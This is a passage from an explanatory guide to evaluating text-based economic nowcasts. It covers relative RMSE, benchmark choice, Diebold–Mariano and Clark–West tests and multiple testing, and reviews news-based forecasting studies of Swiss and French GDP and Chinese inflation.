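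The next step is to look for a rerun with a clean substitute and compare the forecast errors rather than the indicators, because two indicators with a correlation of 0.96 can still differ in the few quarters that determine a test's result. If a paper doesn't disclose where an ingredient came from, that counts as a "no".

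## Measuring the gain over a univariate benchmark

A forecaster who has kept later information out of the test ends up with, say, 40 forecasts from a factor-augmented autoregression and 40 from a benchmark for the same quarters. The usual summary is the relative root mean squared error (relative RMSE):

$$\text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y_t - f_{\text{model},t})^2}{\sum (y_t - f_{\text{benchmark},t})^2}}$$

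Here $y_t$ is the outcome and $f$ is the forecast. A value below one means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. With a relative RMSE of 0.86, the model's mean squared error is 26% lower than the benchmark's, because 0.86² = 0.74. If the benchmark's typical error is 0.5 percentage points, the model's is 0.43.

Papers report the same result in different forms. Stock and Watson used the ratio of mean squared errors, which would be 0.74 here. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), a study of news scored by a language model, reports an out-of-sample R², which is one minus that ratio and would be 26% here. The R² sounds the most impressive, so readers should convert results to the same measure before comparing them.

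### Choosing the benchmark

There are four common univariate benchmarks. The historical mean predicts average past growth, and the random walk repeats the latest growth rate. The other two are the one-lag autoregression, or AR(1), and an autoregression whose lags the forecaster selects with the BIC. (A random walk with drift in the *level* of GDP amounts to the historical mean of growth, so it matters which version a paper uses.)

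A text model can beat a weak benchmark even when the text adds no information. Suppose the target follows an AR(1) and such a model is exactly as accurate as the true AR(1). The table shows the model's RMSE relative to each of the two simpler benchmarks.

| Autocorrelation of the target | Against the historical mean | Against the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
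| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

For GDP growth, which has an autocorrelation of around 0.3, a random walk is so weak a benchmark that beating it by 19% is unimpressive. For a persistent series such as the unemployment rate, the historical mean is too easy to beat. An autoregression is the safest benchmark for both, but it can have too many lags. Under the formula of Belkin and colleagues, estimating four lags from 40 quarters when one would do raises the autoregression's squared error by about 9%. A model that only matches the one-lag autoregression would then have a relative RMSE of 0.96.

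Even a good autoregression uses no information about the current quarter, so almost any timely indicator will beat it when the economy suddenly collapses. Burri's end-of-quarter bridge nowcasts had a relative RMSE of 0.67 against an AR(1) over the full period to 2021, but 1.07 against a bridge equation with the KOF Economic Barometer, so they were slightly less accurate than that equation. The AR(1) comparison measures the gain over having only GDP data, and most forecasters also have other indicators.

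The benchmark must also have the same GDP data as the model. Burri re-estimated the AR(1) on the GDP vintage available at each date, and its relative accuracy improved about 20 working days before the end of the quarter, when new GDP figures came out. If the benchmark were instead one release behind the model, and GDP growth had an autocorrelation of 0.6, a text model whose indicators added no information would have a relative RMSE of 0.86.

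The estimation window needs the same care, especially after 2020. For example, growth might have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.3 over 100 quarters. Replacing two of those quarters with a fall of 8% and a rebound of 8%, measured from the mean, changes the estimated coefficient to about −0.4. An autoregression estimated on those data forecasts ordinary quarters very badly. A researcher who drops the pandemic quarters when estimating the text model must drop them for the benchmark too.

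### When the model earned its gain

A single ratio hides the timing of the gain. To reveal it, forecasters plot the cumulative difference in squared errors,

$$C_t = \sum_{s \le t}\left(e_{1,s}^2 - e_{2,s}^2\right)$$

where $e_1$ is the benchmark's error and $e_2$ the model's. The line rises in quarters when the model was more accurate and falls when the benchmark was.

Suppose that in 38 of 40 quarters the benchmark's squared error is 0.25 and the model's is 0.27. In the other two quarters, both during a crisis, the benchmark's is 16 and the model's is 9. The relative RMSE is 0.83, although the model was less accurate in 95% of the quarters. A plot of the cumulative difference in squared error, benchmark minus model, would slope gently downwards apart from two upward jumps of 7.

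Burri plotted the differences quarter by quarter and found that most of the gain before the pandemic came from the financial crisis. The chart for 2019 to 2021 needed a scale about 15 times as large as the one for 2004 to 2019.

Another option is to report a separate ratio for each year, as de Bondt and Sun do for the euro area in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*. They used a language model to score the press releases of a business survey, and added the scores to existing nowcasts and to the first official GDP estimate. The ratios varied widely, with large gains in 2017 and losses in 2023 and 2024. The benchmarks' errors were tiny in those last two years, so even small errors in the model looked large by comparison. A ratio based on four quarters is easily distorted when the benchmark's error is small. The cumulative line avoids this problem because it never divides by that error.

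### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference in squared errors could be due to chance. With $d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$ and $P$ forecasts, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{P}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. In the example with two crisis quarters, the mean is 0.33, the standard deviation is 1.55 and the statistic is 1.35. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so the difference isn't significant.

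For forecasts more than one period ahead, the denominator must also include the covariances between neighbouring differences, which can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative in small samples, which leaves the statistic undefined. One solution is a variance estimator that cannot be negative.

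A more basic problem arises when one model contains the other. A factor-augmented autoregression reduces to the plain autoregression if the factor's coefficient is zero. If the factor is useless, the two models make identical errors at their true coefficients, so every $d_t$ and its variance are zero. With estimated coefficients, their errors differ only because of estimation noise. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, explain that the test statistic's numerator and denominator then shrink towards zero at the same rate as the sample grows, and the statistic does not follow a normal distribution.

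The test statistic is also not centred on zero when the extra predictors are useless, because estimating a coefficient that is really zero raises the larger model's expected squared error. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated 48 such settings. A test at the 10% level should have rejected the smaller model 10% of the time, but the median rate was 0.8%, so the test can easily miss a useful factor.

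Burri's bridge equation has no lag of GDP, so it doesn't contain the autoregression. The two models still overlap, because both reduce to a constant if neither news nor past growth predicts GDP growth. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle such cases by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the test statistic.

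### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West remove the expected penalty for noise. Let $f_1$ be the autoregression's forecast and $f_2$ the factor model's. The factor model's error is then $e_2 = e_1 + (f_1 - f_2)$. Squaring it and subtracting from $e_1^2$ gives

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = 2e_1(f_2 - f_1) - (f_1 - f_2)^2.$$

If the factor is useless, the autoregression's errors are unrelated to anything the factor adds, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term can never be positive, which is why the larger model tends to lose. Adding it back gives the adjusted difference:

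$$e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (f_1 - f_2)^2\right] = 2e_1(f_2 - f_1)$$

In the worked example from the section on factor-augmented autoregressions, the autoregression predicted growth of 0.33% and the factor model −0.02%. If growth turns out to be 0.10%, the errors are −0.23 and 0.12, and their squares are 0.053 and 0.014. The squared gap between the forecasts is 0.35² = 0.123. The adjusted difference is 0.053 − (0.014 − 0.123) = 0.161, compared with 0.039 without the adjustment.

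The forecaster calculates this for every quarter and divides the average by its standard error. The one-sided critical values are 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. In the same simulations, the median rejection rates for useless predictors were 8% and 4%, so the test still rejects slightly less often than it should. For longer horizons and short samples, Clark and West found that a bootstrap works distinctly better than these critical values.

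These results apply to observed predictors, but factors have to be estimated. Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2016), in *Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated Factors*, give conditions under which the published critical values for two related tests still hold when the factors are estimated. In their simulations, estimating the factors barely changed the rate of false positives but made real gains harder to detect.

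*Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (Morico and Stauskas, 2025) uses the average of each group of series as a factor, which would suit text indicators sorted by subject. Some of its tests average the squared errors of the factor-augmented model and the benchmark over partly different stretches of the test period. The difference between the two averages then has a positive variance even when the forecasts are identical, so the test statistic follows a normal distribution in large samples. The tests remain valid when there are more groups than true factors.

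### A useful factor can still give worse forecasts

If growth in the example had been 0.20% instead of 0.10%, the autoregression's error would have been −0.13 and the factor model's 0.22, so the autoregression would have been more accurate. Yet the adjusted difference would have been 2 × (−0.13) × (−0.35) = 0.091, which counts in the factor's favour because the factor moved the forecast in the right direction, though too far.

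The Clark–West test assesses whether the factor belongs in the true model, not whether the factor model forecast more accurately in the sample. Clark and West applied it to forecasts of US growth from 1985 to 2004, comparing an AR(1) with a model that added four lags of a factor index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. With a rolling window, the AR(1) had the lower mean squared error, 3.89 against 3.93, but the adjusted statistic was 2.07, so the test clearly rejected the AR(1).

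Combination weights help to make sense of this result. Let $w$ be the weight on the factor model, and $1-w$ the weight on the autoregression, that would have given the smallest squared error over the test period. It is

$$w = \frac{\sum e_1(f_2 - f_1)}{\sum (f_2 - f_1)^2}.$$

If $D$ is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, the unadjusted difference in mean squared errors is $(2w-1)D$ and the adjusted difference is $2wD$. The Clark–West statistic is therefore positive whenever $w$ is above zero, even though the factor model has a lower mean squared error than the autoregression only if $w$ is above one half.

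In the Chicago example, $D$ was between 1.0 and 1.1, so $w$ was about 0.48. A simple average of the two forecasts would have had a mean squared error of about 3.65, 6% less than the AR(1)'s. A significant Clark–West test with a relative RMSE near one is thus a reason to combine the forecasts, or to shrink the factor's coefficient, instead of discarding the factor.

The autoregression encompasses the factor model if $w$ is zero, meaning that the factor model's forecast adds nothing to it. Stock and Watson's weight of 0.76 for industrial production is far from zero and two standard errors above one half. These weights are estimated in hindsight, whereas in a real forecast they must come from past errors only, as in Ellingsen and colleagues, who updated their weights throughout the test. With few past errors, equal weights are usually safer.

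A forecaster who cares only about accuracy needs a different test. Estimating a factor's coefficient adds error to the forecast, so even a factor with real predictive power improves accuracy only if it removes more error than the estimation adds. When the estimation sample grows from 60 to 100 quarters over the test period, the added error averages about 1.3% of the error variance. Clark and McCracken test the null hypothesis that the two effects are equal, using a bootstrap to find the critical values.

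A simpler way is to use a rolling window of fixed length. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes this approach, which Giacomini and White introduced in 2006, as one of the two main methods of inference. It compares the forecasts as they were made, including estimation error, so the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is appropriate.

### Too few quarters

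Even with the right test, 40 quarters provide little evidence. The next table shows roughly how low the relative RMSE must be for a gain to be significant at the 5% level in the Diebold–Mariano test. It assumes that the errors are normal and uncorrelated over time, and each column uses a different correlation between the two models' errors.

| Test quarters | Error correlation 0.90 | Error correlation 0.98 |
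|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Carriero and colleagues found a median gain of 2% for official data. A gain that small would be undetectable for a single quarterly target, even after 40 years. An insignificant result for GDP is therefore weak evidence that text doesn't help. Monthly targets such as employment provide three times as many observations.

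Crises make the problem worse. If the whole gain comes from $k$ quarters of equal size and the models tie in all the others, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is only slightly above $\sqrt{k}$, however large the gain. One such quarter gives about 1.0 and two give about 1.4, so at least three are needed for significance at the 5% level.

This explains why the gain in Burri's results became statistically significant without the pandemic quarters, when it was smaller but much more consistent. The relative RMSE was 0.67 for the full period, which was not significant. It was 0.87 without the second and third quarters of 2020, significant at the 10% level, and 0.86 without 2008 and 2009 as well, significant at the 5% level.

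Researchers should report the gain both with and without the excluded quarters, and choose those quarters by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecast errors. Dropping the quarters in which GDP moved most also drops the quarters in which an autoregression must fail. De Bondt and Sun excluded a quarter if the survey index, which was available at the time, averaged below 40 or changed by more than 10 points in three months. This rule removed the first quarter of 2009 and the first three of 2020.

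The figure that excludes crises shouldn't be the main result by default, since a forecaster may want text indicators precisely for crisis quarters. Mean absolute errors are a compromise because they give extreme quarters less weight than RMSE does. In the example with two crisis quarters, the ratio of mean absolute errors is 0.95 and the relative RMSE is 0.83.

### Testing many indicators

If a researcher tests 200 useless indicators at the 5% level, some will look significant by chance. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each indicator needs a p-value below 0.00025. Few real predictors could reach that with 40 quarters of data.

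The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the indicators that the researcher declares significant. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $k$ is the rank, $m$ the number of tests and $q$ the tolerated share. All indicators up to that rank count as significant. With 200 tests and a tolerated share of 5%, the first four thresholds are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. If the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.002, and no later one passes, the researcher keeps three indicators. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) applies this procedure to 60 combinations of signals and assets, and uses the Clark–West statistic to judge its forecasts.

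Choosing among whole models requires a different method, the model confidence set, which *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses as one of its checks. The researcher starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If they are not, the researcher drops the worst model and repeats the test until it finds no significant difference in accuracy among those that remain. With 40 quarters of data, most models will probably remain because the sample is too small to tell them apart.

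Picking the best of 36 unrelated versions of a model raises the 5% critical value from 1.645 to about 3.0. A gain that comes from only two crisis quarters could never produce a test statistic that large. Extracting one factor without using GDP avoids much of this problem because it requires one test instead of 200.

### Which GDP figure counts as the outcome

Scoring forecasts against a different data release can reverse the ranking of two models. BEA first estimated US growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% and later raised it to 2.2%. Suppose a text model had predicted 2.0% and an autoregression 1.3%. The autoregression would be closer to the first estimate, with an error of 0.2 points instead of 0.5, but the text model would be closer to the revised one, with an error of 0.2 points instead of 0.9.

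The first release is the right figure to score forecasts against for someone who has to predict the published number, such as a bond trader. A central bank cares more about what the economy actually did, which suggests using a later figure. Burri scored every forecast against the GDP data published in December 2021, and de Bondt and Sun also used the latest data they had.

Scoring all quarters against a single late vintage is uneven, because the statistical office has revised the old quarters many times and the newest hardly at all. This probably contributed to the near-zero errors of the first GDP estimate in the last two years of de Bondt and Sun's sample, since those quarters had had little time to be revised. Burri's comparison of the nowcasts with the first release stops at 2020, the last year for which GDP included the comprehensive annual figures. For US data, scoring every quarter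 against its third release compares them all at the same stage of revision. The researcher should choose the target release before the test and report results against a second release as a check.

### Scoring ranges and tail risks

All the measures so far judge a single number, but a central bank may want to know how bad growth could get. A quantile forecast gives a value that growth should fall below with a stated probability, such as 5%. Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler (2023), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Tail Risk in Real Time*, score such forecasts from news and official data with

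$$QS_\tau = (y - Q_\tau)\left(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y \le Q_\tau\}\right)$$

where $Q_\tau$ is the forecast for probability $\tau$, and the last term is one if the outcome is at or below the forecast and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. At 5%, a point of error costs 0.95 if growth falls below the forecast and 0.05 if it ends up above, so the cheapest forecast over many periods is the true 5% quantile.

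The same two forecasts are 0.33% from the autoregression and −0.02% from the factor model, with error variances of 0.30 and 0.265. If the errors are normal, the 5% quantiles are −0.57% for the autoregression and −0.87% for the factor model. When growth is 0.10%, the autoregression scores slightly better, 0.03 against 0.05, because its quantile is closer to the outcome. When growth is −2%, the factor model scores better, 1.07 against 1.36.

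Two other scores evaluate the whole forecast distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average quantile score over all probabilities. The log score penalises very large errors much more heavily. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an outcome eight points from the centre puts the log score 128 below its maximum, compared with 0.5 on average. The CRPS rises to 7.7 from an average of 0.28. A single pandemic quarter can therefore decide a comparison of log scores, while other quarters still have some influence on a comparison of CRPS.

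Testing tail forecasts takes even more data than testing point forecasts. In 40 quarters, growth should fall below a correct 5% quantile only twice, and there is a 13% chance that it never does. Adämmer and colleagues forecast monthly series from August 1999 to December 2021, a span of 269 months in which about 13 outcomes should fall below that quantile.

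## When text improves on a model that uses only past values

In studies of Swiss and French GDP, text helped estimate growth in the current quarter but did not help forecast quarterly growth one quarter ahead. Compared with an autoregression, it reduced the typical error by roughly 10% to 25% in Switzerland outside crises, and by up to 8% in France. A study of Chinese inflation reported gains of a similar size, but from very little data.

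### Swiss GDP from titles and opening lines

Burri tested one of the simplest versions of the method on about 900,000 titles, opening lines and short excerpts from three Swiss newspapers, counting a text twice if two searches found it. Burri turned these texts into fourteen daily indicators and extracted one factor from them. The factor had a correlation of 0.57 with GDP growth in the same quarter, slightly weaker than the recession count's 0.63.

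Burri then used the factor in a bridge equation, a MIDAS regression and an iterative MIDAS regression, and compared their forecasts of quarterly growth with those of an AR(1). Burri treats a quarter as 60 working days. The table shows relative RMSEs for 2002 to 2021. The second column of results excludes the second and third quarters of 2020, and the third also excludes 2008 and 2009. An asterisk marks a gain significant at the 10% level or better.

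| Date of the forecast | Model | Full period | Without the pandemic | Without either crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the quarter | Bridge | 0.67 | 0.87* | 0.86* |
| | MIDAS | 0.69 | 0.78* | 0.74* |
| | Iterative MIDAS | 0.72 | 0.80* | 0.77* |
| 39 days before the end | Bridge | 0.86* | 0.81* | 0.78* |
| | MIDAS | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | Iterative MIDAS | 0.86* | 0.78* | 0.73* |
| 79 days before the end (late in the previous quarter) | Bridge | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
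| | Iterative MIDAS | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 119 days before the end (start of the previous quarter) | Bridge | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| | Iterative MIDAS | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The gain appears early in the quarter. With the pandemic excluded, iterative MIDAS was significantly more accurate than the AR(1) after only about seven working days of news. Outside crises, the bridge had a larger advantage after a month of news (0.78) than at the end of the quarter (0.86), probably because the AR(1) benefits from the GDP figure released late in the quarter, which the bridge doesn't use. Adding last quarter's growth to the bridge would remove that disadvantage.

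Iterative MIDAS looks like the best model in calm periods, but its advantage depends on the formula for the weights. When Burri tried Legendre polynomials, another flexible family of weights, the end-of-quarter ratio without the pandemic rose from 0.80 to 0.87, the same as the bridge equation's. Recession counts mattered more, and Burri reports that including them greatly improved the nowcasts.

A nowcast from news can be nearly as accurate as the first official GDP estimate, which Switzerland publishes about nine weeks after the quarter ends. Measured against later GDP figures, the RMSE of iterative MIDAS was 5% larger than that of the first estimate outside crises, but more than twice as large when the crises were included.

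### Full articles, language models and dynamic factors

In a 2026 version of the study, published in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*, Burri tested full articles instead of opening lines, language-model labels instead of keywords, and a dynamic factor instead of a static one. None of these changes systematically improved the forecasts, and indicators from full articles often did worse. The language model cost more and was harder to keep unchanged over time. The gains from the simple version again remained when Burri excluded the pandemic and the financial crisis.

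The result for full articles is plausible because journalists usually put the main message in the first lines, and the rest of an article adds background and quotations that may have little to do with the current state of the economy. A forecaster can therefore start with free titles and opening lines, and pay for an archive of full articles only if a test shows that it helps.

### A richer indicator for the same economy

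Beck and colleagues reached a more favourable result for a richer method. They used their embedding indicator to forecast Swiss GDP growth with the regression

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,y_{t-1} + \gamma\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y$ is growth from the same quarter of the previous year, $t$ is the current quarter, and $x_t$ is the average of the indicator over the quarter's first two months. Other versions add the first 7, 14 or 21 days of the third month. The benchmark is the same equation without $x_t$. Beck and colleagues started with eight quarters of data and re-estimated both models each quarter.

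The next table shows mean absolute errors relative to the benchmark, so its ratios are not directly comparable with Burri's. The dictionary indicator comes from the same archive.

| Sample | Indicator | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2025 | Embeddings, two months | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | Embeddings, two months and 7 days | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
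| | Embeddings, two months and 14 days | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Embeddings, two months and 21 days | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| | Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2009–2025 | Embeddings, two months | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | Dictionary | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 2014–2025 | Embeddings, two months | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| | Dictionary | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Over the full sample, all the gains from embeddings are significant at the 10% level. In the sample that starts in 2009, they are much smaller, and only the gain at two quarters ahead is borderline significant. For comparison, the purchasing managers' index for manufacturing had ratios of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.84 over the full sample.

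The large gains one and two quarters ahead seem to contradict Burri, who found none for the next quarter. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of target. If $q$ is quarterly growth, year-on-year growth two quarters ahead is approximately

$$y_{t+2} \approx q_{t-1} + q_t + q_{t+1} + q_{t+2}.$$

This sum includes growth in the current quarter, $q_t$, which the statistical office has not yet published. An indicator that measures only the current quarter will therefore improve the "two quarters ahead" forecast too.

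Suppose growth rates in different quarters are unrelated, and an indicator reduces the squared error for current-quarter growth by 26%, as Burri's bridge equation did outside crises. Suppose also the indicator contains no information about later quarters. It would still reduce the RMSE for year-on-year growth by 8% in the current quarter and by about 4% at both longer horizons.

That accounts for only part of the gains in the full sample. The embedding indicator was also somewhat correlated with later growth. Its correlation with quarterly growth was 0.46 in the same quarter, 0.27 one quarter later and 0.11 two quarters later. From 2009 onwards, the three correlations were only 0.36, 0.08 and −0.05. The evidence that news predicts the next quarter therefore comes largely from the first ten years of the sample, which include the start of the financial crisis.

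### Why embeddings beat one dictionary but language models did not beat keywords

The embedding indicator clearly outperformed the dictionary in Beck and colleagues' tests, but language-model labels brought no systematic gain in Burri's. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used very different word-counting methods as baselines.

Beck and colleagues translated an English lexicon of more than 6,000 words into German and applied it to German-language articles. Burri used a lexicon made for German, scored only the words near an economic keyword, and added the recession counts. Each of Burri's choices removes some of the errors that a better language model would otherwise correct. Short texts also give a language model less information, because they contain little context beyond the words around the keyword.

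Beck and colleagues' two indicators also differed less in some respects than their forecast errors imply. The dictionary indicator had a correlation of 0.57 with year-on-year growth in the same quarter, compared with 0.60 for the embedding indicator. The difference was larger for growth two quarters later (0.48 against 0.64).

Hindsight could explain some of the advantage of embeddings, since the network and the synthetic training articles date from the 2020s. But a language model labelling old Swiss news would have had similar hindsight, and it didn't improve Burri's forecasts much. The two studies also differ in their targets, newspapers and richer methods, so neither is conclusive. The most useful test would apply Burri's keywords to Beck and colleagues' archive and forecast the same growth rates with both indicators.

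Other work confirms that language-model scores can help but does not show that they are necessary, since word counts might have achieved much of the same gain. Kwon and colleagues found that their sentiment indices improved the forecasts of simple statistical models. *Measuring Economic Sentiment from Open-Ended Survey Comments Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to score Swiss firms' comments in business surveys. The resulting indicator nowcast GDP at least as well as traditional benchmarks.

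For now, keywords are the baseline a language model should beat. A general-purpose dictionary applied to whole articles is too weak a comparison.

### French GDP and *Le Monde*

Bortoli, Combes and Renault (2018), in *Nowcasting GDP Growth by Reading Newspapers*, collected 1.4 million articles published online since 1990 by a single general newspaper, *Le Monde*. They used a classifier to remove articles that weren't about economics and a count of place names to remove those mainly about other countries. They also excluded articles that reported official statistics, so that the indicator would not simply repeat published data. About 195,000 articles remained.

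The study measured tone with its own French dictionary, which includes pairs of words because "increase" is good news about growth but bad news about unemployment. It added the monthly average of the scores to an AR(1) for quarterly growth. Each month of the quarter had its own regression, which used all the news up to that point.

The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for forecasts of the first published GDP figure from the second quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2017.

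| Forecast from the end of | AR(1) | AR(1) with news tone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 of the previous quarter | 0.406 | 0.397 | 0.98 |
| Month 2 of the previous quarter | 0.394 | 0.395 | 1.00 |
| Month 3 of the previous quarter | 0.394 | 0.393 | 1.00 |
| Month 1 of the quarter | 0.393 | 0.380 | 0.97 |
| Month 2 of the quarter | 0.404 | 0.373 | 0.92 |
| Month 3 of the quarter | 0.404 | 0.373 | 0.92 |

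None of these gains is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the indicator because 8% is close to the smallest gain that a test on 70 quarters can reliably detect. The in-sample fit suggests a similar gain. With the quarter's news complete, adding tone raised the regression's adjusted R² from about 4% to 21%, which corresponds to a 9% smaller typical error.

The improvement from 0.97 to 0.92 overstates the value of the second month's news, because the AR(1)'s forecasts got worse when it switched to a more recent GDP figure that month. The error of the model with tone fell by only 2%.

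Bortoli and colleagues also tried replacing the dictionary with a penalised regression that selected from about 6,000 candidate predictors, made from the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its ratios were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.95 in the three months of the quarter, about as good as the dictionary's, but only the last was significant. This is better than one might expect with roughly 100 quarters of data, though the dictionary did more to improve a model that already contained a business survey.

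The French statistical office's business climate survey was more useful on its own than *Le Monde*. It lowered the AR(1)'s error by 13% in the first month of the quarter and by 8% to 9% in the next two. A model with both had errors about 18% below the AR(1)'s in the second and third months, so *Le Monde* contained information that the survey did not.

### Chinese inflation and social media

Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, used social media posts to predict monthly consumer price inflation in China. They started with about 120 million Weibo posts from 2019 to 2023 that contained words such as "price", "rent" or "expensive". GPT-4 labelled 20,000 of them. Smaller language models trained on those labels then removed advertisements and irrelevant posts, and gave each of the remaining 5.8 million posts an inflation score between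 zero and one. The average score for each day forms a daily inflation index.

Fan and colleagues tested two ways of adding text to an autoregression for inflation, one using two LDA topics and the other using two features of an embedding. They then tested both in a joint model that also includes surprises in the daily index, meaning the part of the index that its own past and the text features don't predict.

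The table shows RMSEs relative to the plain autoregression. Fan and colleagues used eight test windows of 8 to 15 months, all ending in December 2023.

| Model | Last 8 months | Last 11 months | Last 15 months | Average of all eight windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Embedding features | 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Topics and daily index | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
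| Embedding features and daily index | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Historical mean | 0.91 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The best average, 0.848, overstates the improvement because the windows overlap. There are only 15 distinct test months, and the average counts the last eight in every window. Over all 15 months, the model with this average reduced the error by only 2%, while the simpler model with topics reduced it by 11%. Adding language-model scores to the topics therefore brought no reliable gain.

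The comparison also gives the text models an advantage, because their forecasts for each month use posts from that month, whereas the autoregression uses no data from after the start of the test window. Someone forecasting inflation 15 months ahead would not have those posts, and someone who did have them would normally also have recent inflation figures, which would improve the autoregression. The results therefore show that posts contain information about inflation in the same month, which is a much weaker finding than that they can be used to forecast it a year ahead.

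The embedding features failed for Fan and colleagues, although embeddings worked well for Beck and colleagues. Fan and colleagues selected their two features using only 34 months of data, from January 2019 to October 2021. Even if several hundred candidate features were all unrelated to inflation, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with it over 34 months. Beck and colleagues avoided this risk by fitting the weights of their tone classifier without GDP data. An embedding needs this kind of separate training before it is used in a regression on a short sample.

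### How much of the quarter's news is necessary

In the GDP studies, news from the last weeks of a quarter usually adds little. Outside crises, one month of news was enough for most of the gain in Switzerland. Extending the embedding indicator into the third month barely changed the current-quarter errors, and in France the third month made no difference.

The 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 weights that convert monthly growth rates into quarterly growth help to explain this. If monthly growth rates are unrelated and equally variable, their shares of the variance of quarterly growth are proportional to the squared weights:

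| Months | Share of the variance of quarterly growth |
|---|---|
| Last two months of the previous quarter | 26% |
| First month of the quarter | 47% |
| Second month | 21% |
| Third month | 5% |

By the end of a quarter's first month, nearly 75% of the variation in its growth rate is already determined. News from the third month can still correct estimates of growth in the earlier months, but growth in the third month itself adds little to the variation.

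The fourth-quarter forecast made on 17 December depends little on the missing fortnight, because about 95% of the variation comes from months that are already over. A shock in December would affect the first quarter far more than the fourth, so December news matters more for the first-quarter forecast.

The pandemic was an exception to the early gains. Over the full Swiss sample, the bridge's ratio improved from 0.86 after a month of news to 0.67 at the end of the quarter. One likely reason is that the auxiliary model, which predicts the rest of the quarter's news, forecast a quick return to normal in the spring of 2020, and the length of the slump became clear only as the actual news came in.

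### Do the gains come only from crises?

Burri concludes that text improves nowcasts mainly in times of economic distress. Most of the total reduction in squared errors does occur then, but text may still be useful in calm periods.

In Burri's charts, the AR(1)'s end-of-quarter RMSE is about 1.5 percentage points over the full period, 0.7 without the two pandemic quarters, and 0.5 without the financial crisis as well. The bridge's RMSE is 0.67, 0.87 and 0.86 times the AR(1)'s in these three samples. By a rough calculation, the two pandemic quarters account for around 90% of the total reduction in squared errors, the eight quarters of 2008 and 2009 for about 5%, and the remaining 70 quarters for another 5%.

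Yet in those 70 quarters the bridge reduced the RMSE by 14%, from about 0.50 to 0.43 percentage points, and iterative MIDAS reduced it by 23%. Both gains were significant. The share from calm quarters is small because the AR(1)'s errors in those quarters are small.

The results of Beck and colleagues look less favourable. Their cumulative errors improved most during the financial crisis and the pandemic, and changed little for long periods in between. In the sample from 2009, which still includes the pandemic, the ratio for the current quarter was only 0.94. But this ratio is for year-on-year growth, which makes an indicator look much less useful because three of the four quarters are already known. By the earlier calculation, an indicator as good as Burri's would have had a ratio of about 0.92 for that target. The two Swiss studies therefore differ less than their headline numbers do. For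 the next quarter, the gain depended heavily on the sample, and the ratio was exactly one from 2009 onwards.

The French and Chinese studies add little here. Bortoli and colleagues did not report results that exclude 2008 and 2009. Fan and colleagues repeated their tests on the last six months of 2021 and of 2023. Their joint model usually did better than the benchmarks in both periods, but six months is too short to distinguish a crisis from a calm period.

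Text is also more useful at the start of a crisis than during the recovery. The Swiss factor began to fall in late February 2020, well before any official GDP figure for the period was published. In the recoveries from both crises, however, a bridge equation with the KOF Economic Barometer gave more accurate nowcasts than the news did. Tone in *Le Monde* likewise improved only gradually after 2009, although French GDP rebounded strongly, and the two series did not realign until activity slumped again in 2011.

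One plausible cause is that journalists prefer bad news. Burri notes that they write more about recessions than about periods of growth. An economy can also grow quickly while its level of activity is still low. Articles about high unemployment and closed shops are then accurate but misleading about growth. A model that uses both the level of tone and its change might respond sooner to a recovery.

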